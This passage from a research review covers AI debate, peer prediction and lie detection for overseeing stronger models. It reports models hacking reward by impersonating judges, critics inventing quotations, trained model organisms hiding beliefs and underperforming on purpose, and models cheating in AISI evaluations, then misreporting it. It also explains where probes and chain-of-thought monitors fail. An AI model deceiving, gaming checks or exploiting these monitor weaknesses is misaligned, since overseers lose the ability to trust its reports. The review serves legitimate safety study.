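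*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One system writes a large change to a program, and a critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which calls an outside library, and the first system points to the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live program uses a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. An engineer can look up the version number in seconds, without understanding the rest of the change.

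Comparing the answers of several systems could close a knowledge gap that exists because the systems reason better or use more computation than the judge, as long as their dispute ends in something the judge can check. It would not help much if only one system had seen the evidence and nobody could look at it again. A system with unfamiliar concepts would also have to translate them into terms the judge understands before the judge could settle the dispute.

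### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can exploit the rule that the opponent must find the false step. Suppose an argument consists of 100 claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. An honest critic may know that the conclusion is wrong but has only a 1% chance of picking the false claim, so it would probably challenge a true one and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose unprompted in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

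An earlier remedy required the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which would remove much of the benefit of debating only the disputed parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the critic has to do. A prover breaks the conclusion into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example with 100 claims, the estimator could give each one a probability of 99%. One of those probabilities is badly wrong, but the prover doesn't know which, so it can't reliably win a challenge. If a 1% doubt about each claim is enough to undermine the conclusion, the prover loses.

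An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true may be unstable even if they are all true. For code, the prover could offer many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one matters little. If the only practical argument for the code is unstable, the method rejects it, because it can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one.

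The proof covers an idealised game in which every dispute ends with a reliable human judgement. It is also recent and intricate. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

### Debates in front of weaker judges

Early experiments used reading questions about long passages that the debaters could see but the judges could not. The questions were similar to those that Wen and colleagues used to test human evaluators. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between people helped judges more than hearing from one adviser. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that the judges did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. In both experiments, debaters could quote from the hidden passage,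 so some of the benefit came from showing the judge evidence.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The judge could see the whole problem and was at a disadvantage only in ability, like an engineer who has the code but can't find the bug. Judges were usually more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone.

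*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weak judge. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

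| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
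| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The two smallest gains could be due to chance. In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when a critic was present. In the transcripts of correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

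Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject wrong solutions. Where it helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique achieved nearly all of this, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The experiment covered only five pairs, and the two conditions were either both present or both absent, so it can't show whether a better critic would help a judge that doesn't check.

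The result for Gemini is encouraging because the judge benefited from the critic even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. But someone who can't solve a puzzle can often still test a proposed rule against the examples given with it, while a judge has no such test for a claim that a large program has no flaw.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people's existing beliefs. They chose ten little-known topics in science and technology and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate specific claims about them. About half the human judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

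The share of judges who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a separate group that heard from a single adviser, a format called consultancy, it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people where consultancy doesn't. The improvement is partly a result of the low starting point, because judges who guessed at random between the two claims would have reached 50%. An evaluator who had to rely on the judges' verdicts after a debate would still be wrong about 42% of the time.

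AI judges gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels and let them discuss the debate. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge outvoted by the other two gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and an incorrect one only 17.7%. This may count against the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend. However, the researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may have kept incorrect answers because they were following instructions. Mixing models from several companies reversed the pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of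 panels with seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Models from different companies share many errors, but these differed enough to correct some of one another's errors.

### Training a critic to win

Debate was originally meant to train systems, and training gives both debaters a reason to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts served as the reward. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

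When the judge saw only the solution, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and received more reward for them when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers directly. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. It also kept accuracy near its peak, which matters more when researchers have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

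Training did not make the critic honest. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. In early trials with no limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly made up for the judge's weakness.

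They also tried rewarding the critic only when it convinced the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to do this slowly, even though further tests showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself. A critic may know the truth and still be unable to convince a weak judge of it. This makes the comparison with human oversight less reassuring, because an engineer may be harder to convince of a real but subtle bug than of an invented one.

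In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. This is a mild test of deception because the instruction gave the solver no aim that training continued to reward, and the judge could recognise enough correct solutions for honesty to be rewarded.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

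Peer prediction assesses the experts rather than the question they are answering. In slides about the method, Qiu, Carroll and Allen introduce it with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is 4, because going round the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anybody will say 4. A listener with no idea of the answer could therefore ask everyone to predict the others' answers and trust the person who predicts best.

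In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) present in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the systems only answer the question. Another model, which may be very weak, acts as a scorer. It estimates how likely each system's answer is, first without help and then after reading another system's answer. A system s with answer A_s earns

ln P(A_t | A_s) − ln P(A_t)

for each other system t, where P is the scorer's probability and A_t is the other system's answer. Adding these amounts over all the other systems and scorers gives the total score. No one needs to know the right answer.

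Suppose the scorer gives B's answer a probability of 0.5, and reading A's answer raises this to 0.8. A scores ln(0.8/0.5) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. If A instead gives a misleading answer that lowers the probability to 0.45, it scores ln(0.45/0.5) = ln 0.9, or about −0.11. An answer that doesn't change the probability scores 0, so the method penalises vague answers as well as false ones.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all the systems and scorers have the same prior, or view of how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning that no system can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any system a higher expected reward. A system that honestly reports a mistaken belief is still doing what the method rewards, because the theorem concerns honesty rather than truth.

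Their second theorem allows priors to differ if the groups of systems and scorers are large and varied. The condition is demanding. Each group must contain at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

members, where I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far priors differ, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers, ε is the largest gain still available from lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For questions with four options, if I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 720 systems and as many scorers. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't promise it, and the main training experiment used four systems and one scorer.

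### Very small models as scorers

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on pairs of answers with very different peer prediction scores, teaching it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The scores came from SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model. The questions covered 85 subjects and had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

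They then tested whether the scores could separate honest systems from copies told to deceive. The systems had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the scorers had between 135 million and 7 billion. Ordinary judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive systems were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the system was more than 100 times larger than the scorer.

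Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the scorer to a juror. A well-informed juror can work out most of the case alone, so a witness's honesty has little effect on what the juror expects. A juror who knows very little depends heavily on the witness, so an honest account helps a great deal and a dishonest one does much more harm, which widens the gap between the two accounts' scores.

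The trend is uneven in the more detailed results. With SmolLM-360M as the scorer, an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B, which is still less than half the size of the systems being scored, the honest copy won only 44.3% of the time, worse than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size as those systems, it won 74.1% of the time, so something other than the size gap between scorer and system clearly matters. Even with SmolLM-360M, the deceptive copy scored at least as well as the honest one on about one question in five, so the scores are more useful for comparing systems over many questions than for judging a single answer.

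The method also works better in some subjects than in others. Across topics in mathematics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80. In the humanities the correlation was 0.02. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so topics with higher scores tended to have less accurate answers. An engineer could test the method before relying on it, but only on questions with known answers.

Telling a model to deceive is an artificial way to make it lie, so Qiu and colleagues also used the reading model that Wen and colleagues had trained with human feedback. They found a similar trend. This tests lying less directly than it appears to, because many of that model's false answers were probably guesses.

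### Shared errors, coordination and private knowledge

A shared error can make peer prediction reward the wrong answer. Suppose three systems review the engineer's code, and two of them overlook the same bug and say "safe". Each of their answers helps the scorer predict the other's, so both earn points. Both systems are honest, but the theorem guarantees only honesty, and an engineer who treats a high score as a sign of truth will release bad code. An ideal scorer could use the answer of a system that found the bug to predict that less capable systems would be likely to miss it. A scorer with 135 million parameters may not be able to make that prediction.

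Coordination is a more direct threat, because an equilibrium discourages a system from lying only if the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and found that deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller scorer, SmolLM-360M, honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The researchers had not told the copies to agree on a particular lie. Copies of one model might tell the same lie without communicating, since their shared training could lead them to the same falsehood.

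Debate discourages this kind of cooperation by making one system's gain the other's loss. But if both systems overlook the same bug, the critic won't report it. The reward also gives the critic a reason to object whether or not it believes the objection, so an engineer who can't check the disputed point learns little about which system is honest.

The hardest case is when only one system knows the fact. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues point out that such a system has no incentive to report it, because the fact doesn't help anybody predict the other answers. Suppose only one system has found the bug, and the other two say "safe". The scorer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of their answers. If the honest warning lowers both probabilities to 0.45, the system that gave it loses about 0.21 in total. If that system says "safe" instead and raises both probabilities to 0.8, it gains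 about 0.94.

Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group so large and varied that no system can be sure it is the only one that knows a given fact. They suggest the same remedy against coordination, but admit in the slides that it is not satisfactory for either problem. The remedy also works only if other systems can find the fact. When one system is far ahead of the rest, adding weaker systems gives it more answers to imitate but adds none that can confirm what it found.

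Debate might still work here if the system can turn its private knowledge into something the engineer can check, such as an input that makes the program crash. It then doesn't matter how many other systems have said "safe". If the system keeps quiet, neither debate nor peer prediction would reveal that it knows.

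## Experiments with lie detectors that question a model or read its internal activity

If only one system has found the bug in the engineer's code and it doesn't report it, that system still holds the information the engineer needs. A lie detector that could read this information from the system's internal activity, or draw it out by questioning, would need neither a well-informed judge nor a second opinion. It could even give the engineer the answer, because if the system is lying when it says the code is safe, it must believe the code is unsafe.

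In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI argues for reading a model's internal activity. A model might say "No" by reflex whenever someone asks whether it is misaligned, but a model that lies only when it can get away with it, or that makes up good excuses for suspicious behaviour, has to keep its story consistent. FAR.AI argues that this probably requires the model to represent internally both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A probe that read this representation would use the model's knowledge in place of the evaluator's.

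FAR.AI also built model organisms to show how a judge that sees only text can fail. One served as a judge and rated nearly every transcript accurately, but it always approved transcripts in which it had helped with biological weapons. It recognised its own work without any label identifying the author. Another solved a programming problem by hard-coding the expected result of the only test, then defended this with an argument that convinced Llama-3.1-8B, even though the researchers had warned that judge to look out for the trick. A linear probe is a list of weights, so a model can't persuade it or collude with it.

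The same simplicity also limits probes. A probe has only what it learned from its training examples, without the broad knowledge that a language model used as a judge brings to an unfamiliar case. FAR.AI admits that a probe can pick out the wrong representation and fail on new kinds of text. Models could also learn to hide information from probes. FAR.AI thinks ordinary training is unlikely to cause this, because it puts less pressure on internal activity than on outputs, and because suppressing existing representations tends to make a model less capable.

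### How a probe scores an answer

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token of text, so someone building a probe has to choose which layer and token to read. The last token is a common choice because information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", only the activity at "round" can contain a judgement about the whole sentence.

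If h is the list of numbers and w the list of weights, a linear probe's score is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant. One simple way to find the weights is to average the activity over all the lies, average it over all the honest answers, and subtract. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for lies and (0, 1) for honest answers. The weights would then be (2, 0). With b set to 0, the average lie would score 4 and the average honest answer 0. A new answer with the activity (1.5, 3) would score 3, so it would look more like a lie. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and researchers often use a standard fitting procedure, logistic regression, to choose the weights.

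How many lies a probe catches can depend as much on its threshold as on its weights. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score over many tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a roleplay dataset, down from the original 96%.

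### Early probes for truth

The first probes of this kind tried to separate true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 simple statements about six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with fairly high accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, got similar results with a newer model, LLaMA 30B. They then tried the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than guessing. The probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts when the training data also included the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in slightly different ones.

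Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to train a probe without labels in 2022. This matters for an evaluator with a knowledge gap, who has no labels to give for the questions of most interest. Their method takes pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities. If p(S) is the output for a statement and p(not S) the output for its negation, training minimises

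(p(S) + p(not S) − 1)² + min(p(S), p(not S))².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, even when the model is uncertain.

Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate overall than the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the design that chatbots now use. Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B. Their probes met the method's mathematical requirements very well but were right only 50–57% of the time.

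Properties other than truth also meet those requirements. People who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation, so a probe that tracked popular opinion could score as well as one that tracked the model's own view. Without labels, researchers don't need to know the answers, but they also lack evidence about which property the probe has found.

### Labelling a lie

Most later work trains detectors on lies instead of false statements, which requires establishing what the model believes. Researchers usually do this as Ren and colleagues did for MASK, by comparing a neutral answer with one given under pressure. For example, Hopkins and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about which method cracks passwords quickly. The model chose "rainbow table" when asked plainly, but "brute force attack" when the user first said that they wanted to get into their boss's email without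 permission. The researchers labelled the second answer a lie. They also challenged models with questions such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the models would stand by a false answer.

Researchers use a similar rule when they explicitly tell a model to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model, when told to deceive, gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

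Both kinds of lie detector usually need an answer key, and the key may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model that does not refuse hazardous requests to check the multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects in one of the Liars' Bench datasets. The model flagged the key's answer as wrong for 20% of the questions. It flagged another 8% as having several defensible answers and 2% as having no correct answer. Spot checks by hand found a comparable error rate. Among replies by Llama-3.3-70B, the checking model disagreed with the key for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

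These errors arise because the people who wrote the answer key knew less than they thought. If the key is wrong on a question, and the model matches it when asked neutrally but gives the right answer under pressure, the procedure would label the right answer as a lie. Checking the model's answers for consistency can't show whether the model lied either, for the reasons Smith and colleagues gave about roles and changed beliefs.

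According to *Did you lie?*, two leading kinds of detector did little better than guessing in many of the settings in Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. One was a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other questioned the model about unrelated subjects. But it was hard to tell whether the detectors were at fault, because some of the models may have believed what they were saying.

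### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues therefore built their own tests and compared four detectors on them.

The chain-of-thought judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read a model's reasoning and answer but not the instructions telling the model to lie. The judge rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

Two of the detectors were probes. The Apollo probe, which follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from a model's activity while the model processes simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. To score a reply, it averages its score over the reply's words. For the Did-You-Lie probe, a new design, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activity at its "yes" or "no". They trained this probe on questions about which country a city is in. The training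 examples included models that lied and then either confessed or denied it, so the probe could not learn to rely only on whether the model answered "yes".

The remaining detector, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, it records how much more likely the model is to say "yes" than "no". A classifier then uses the pattern in these 50 numbers to predict whether the model has just lied.

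The first test used trivia questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. The researchers wrote 64 prompts encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lies, with motives such as pressure and roleplay, and collected about 5,000 answers for evaluation. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The 31 models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

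All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging because in the earlier experiments, ordinary judges became less accurate as the systems they checked grew larger. A probe gets its information from the model it is checking, so a more capable model may give it a clearer signal.

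There were large exceptions. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score, but the Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.73 on it, compared with 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B. Most of the judge's performance seems to have come from reading the models' reasoning. On four older models that do not write a chain of thought, including Llama-3.3-70B, the judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored only between 0.52 and 0.60, although it presumably knew many of the trivia answers.

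Even the better-scoring detectors would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. On GLM 5.1, another of the most capable models, the best detector that did not read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If its false-alarm rate were the 1% that the researchers aimed for when setting thresholds, that score would mean it caught 83% of lies. If one answer in every 1,000 were a lie, only about one in 13 of the answers it flagged would be lies.

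### When training puts the lie in

A system that had learned to deceive during training would have no instruction to lie in its prompt, unlike a model that is told to lie. The researchers therefore also built their 13 model organisms, using two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. These models had seven kinds of hidden behaviour. For example, some believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately made mistakes in mathematics, but only when the question was in English.

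To make each model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and what to say about it. They had the original model answer about 2,000 invented questions under that prompt, along with some ordinary trivia. Another AI model tidied up the answers. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the prompt.

The table compares the detectors on the trivia lies and the trained lies. The figures for the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought are medians. The judge's figures for trivia are its scores on the two original models.

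| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | – |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, although its AUROC was still 0.75, because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary instructions and that threshold was badly placed for these conversations. Correcting it would require labelled examples of the new lies.

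The detectors did not all fail for the same reason. The researchers gave the prompt about the user's gender to an original Qwen model that had not been trained in the behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so they failed on this style of lie whether or not it came from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline. Training may have changed how the model represents a lie, or weakened the representation that the probe reads.

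These results are evidence against relying on current probes to catch a system that has learned to lie, but they come from two closely related models trained with the same method. A system that learned to deceive during ordinary training might be easier or harder to catch. Training the models to evade the detectors, which nobody did here, would probably make detection harder.

### Proving that a model believes what it denies

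The judge's 0.82 partly reflects how the researchers chose the examples. To make sure that a model was lying, they kept only the conversations in which its chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. In one, the model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. A judge that reads the reasoning can see evidence of the lie there. The test excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often the judge would miss them.

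Some selection of this kind is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include in their experiments only lies that some method has already detected. Nobody can confidently label the lies of a system that shows no sign of deception, and those lies would worry an evaluator most.

The chain of thought is also imperfect evidence of belief, because the researchers had trained the models to write it. They looked for further evidence in tasks that depended on the hidden belief but did not mention it. For example, they asked a model to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.6 models assumed the gender they had been trained on in 78% of such tasks, and the Qwen 3.5 models in 60%. An earlier model from Liars'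 Bench, trained to believe that the user was male, did so in 49%. The models that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles for a hedge fund.

This is better evidence than a false answer alone, since merely memorising a denial would not lead a model to choose a feminine ending. The method works because people know what behaviour each belief should produce. If a system sorted programs by a property that nobody had named, researchers would struggle to design a task that revealed its beliefs about that property.

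Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. It could be one of several tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is useful even if it comes from general misbehaviour rather than lying. Or it could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". They consider the first use still plausible, but the second far beyond current methods.

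### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether more varied examples would help. They collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models in 12 settings that pressured the models to lie. In one setting, a model learned that it would be shut down permanently if its chess rating went above 1200, and then chose a worse move.

Their detectors were retrained Gemma 3 models rather than probes. Each model read a conversation and answered the question "Did you lie?" with one of two letters. They trained each detector on half the types of lie and tested it on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than asking a model the same question without any retraining. Larger models without special training often did better. Most of the improvement came within the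 first 400 examples, and training on more types of lie did not help detectors generalise.

The detectors worked best on lies similar to those they were trained on. Training on models that denied being able to make pictures out of text characters helped a detector catch deliberate underperformance at chess, since both involve claiming to be less capable. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. A detector could therefore do very well on familiar lies by recognising the setting, without learning anything general about dishonesty.

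One of three possible explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer is that a model may have no access to the process that produced its answer, as with the starred answers. In that case, training cannot teach it to report that process. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to test this explanation.

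Another possibility is that some of the labelled lies were reflexes, which the detectors learned to recognise. The labels for one behaviour, in which a model favours its own earlier statements, were particularly doubtful, and GPT-5 changed 46% of them on review. The remaining explanation is that the pressure or the role changed what the model believed, so the detector learned to detect a change of context.

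In two of these explanations, labeling errors are part of the cause. If they are right, the detectors may be better at finding real lies than the 0.70–0.75 scores suggest, because some of the "lies" they missed were not lies. The high scores on familiar types would then be equally doubtful, since a detector can get a high score by reproducing the labeling errors.

### Using a lie detector during training

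A lie detector can also help decide which of a model's answers to reward. FAR.AI proposed a way to do this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. A probe checks each answer before anyone rates it. A cheap evaluator, who can be fooled, rates the answers that pass, and a better, more expensive one rates those the probe flags. A model trained on these ratings could become honest or learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

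In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tried the method on larger models, with simulated evaluators. The cheap evaluator preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers after training were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. Replacing the expensive evaluator with a penalty for every flagged answer did not clearly increase deception.

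The method worked less well when the probe's training examples came from a different source than the answers it had to check. A probe trained on MASK still kept undetected lies low, but with Qwen models it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Developers would need labelled lies that resemble the answers they will check, which are hard to get for questions beyond the evaluators' knowledge. In these experiments, the facts the model concealed were written in its instructions, so anyone who read the whole conversation could identify the lie. The study did not cover lies that depend on information found only inside the model, or models that write out their reasoning.

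### Asking the model whether it cheated

Questioning a model directly takes less work than building a probe, and it sometimes works. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when they asked it about them. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Some of the lies were easy to spot because the conversation contained an explicit instruction to lie.

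A weaker model's confession may mean very little. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B 22 questions about its aims and training, and it falsely confessed on four of them, for instance by saying it had a hidden objective. They then questioned a version that did have one, which was to exploit flaws in how AI answers are scored. This model said "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. It denied having been trained to exploit scoring flaws, but falsely confessed to wanting to take over the world.

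In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence from more realistic work in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI defined cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. No prompt encouraged cheating. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions to identify cheating, and AISI treats the resulting counts as minimum estimates.

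All five models tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

When AISI asked the models what they had done, they did not reliably admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said that the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. The chain of thought was often no more helpful, because models frequently took the forbidden step without reasoning about whether it was cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each step, rarely wrote any for that one. In other runs, a model considered whether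 an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI could compare these answers with a record of what each model had done, but there is no record of what a model believes about a piece of code. The cheating tests show that a model's account can be wrong even about actions that people can check, but not how often the models knew it was wrong.

Models' written reasoning is likely to become less reliable as evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of new models that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The judge that did best in *Did you lie?* would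 lose much of its advantage if models stopped writing down what they were hiding.

### Labels come from what people already know

A probe could in principle make up for that loss, even when nobody knows the right answer to the question being asked. But someone must know the answers to the questions used to build and test the probe. In nearly all of these experiments, the lies concerned trivia, textbook facts, information in the prompt, or behaviour that the researchers had trained into the model.

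Levinstein and Herrmann explain why this is more than a shortage of data. A probe learns to predict its labels, and people can label a statement with confidence only if they know whether it is true. Among such statements, truth correlates with many other properties. Rather than truth alone, the probe might detect whether a statement is true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or accepted by some particular person. A probe that detected any of these would get excellent results on the available tests.

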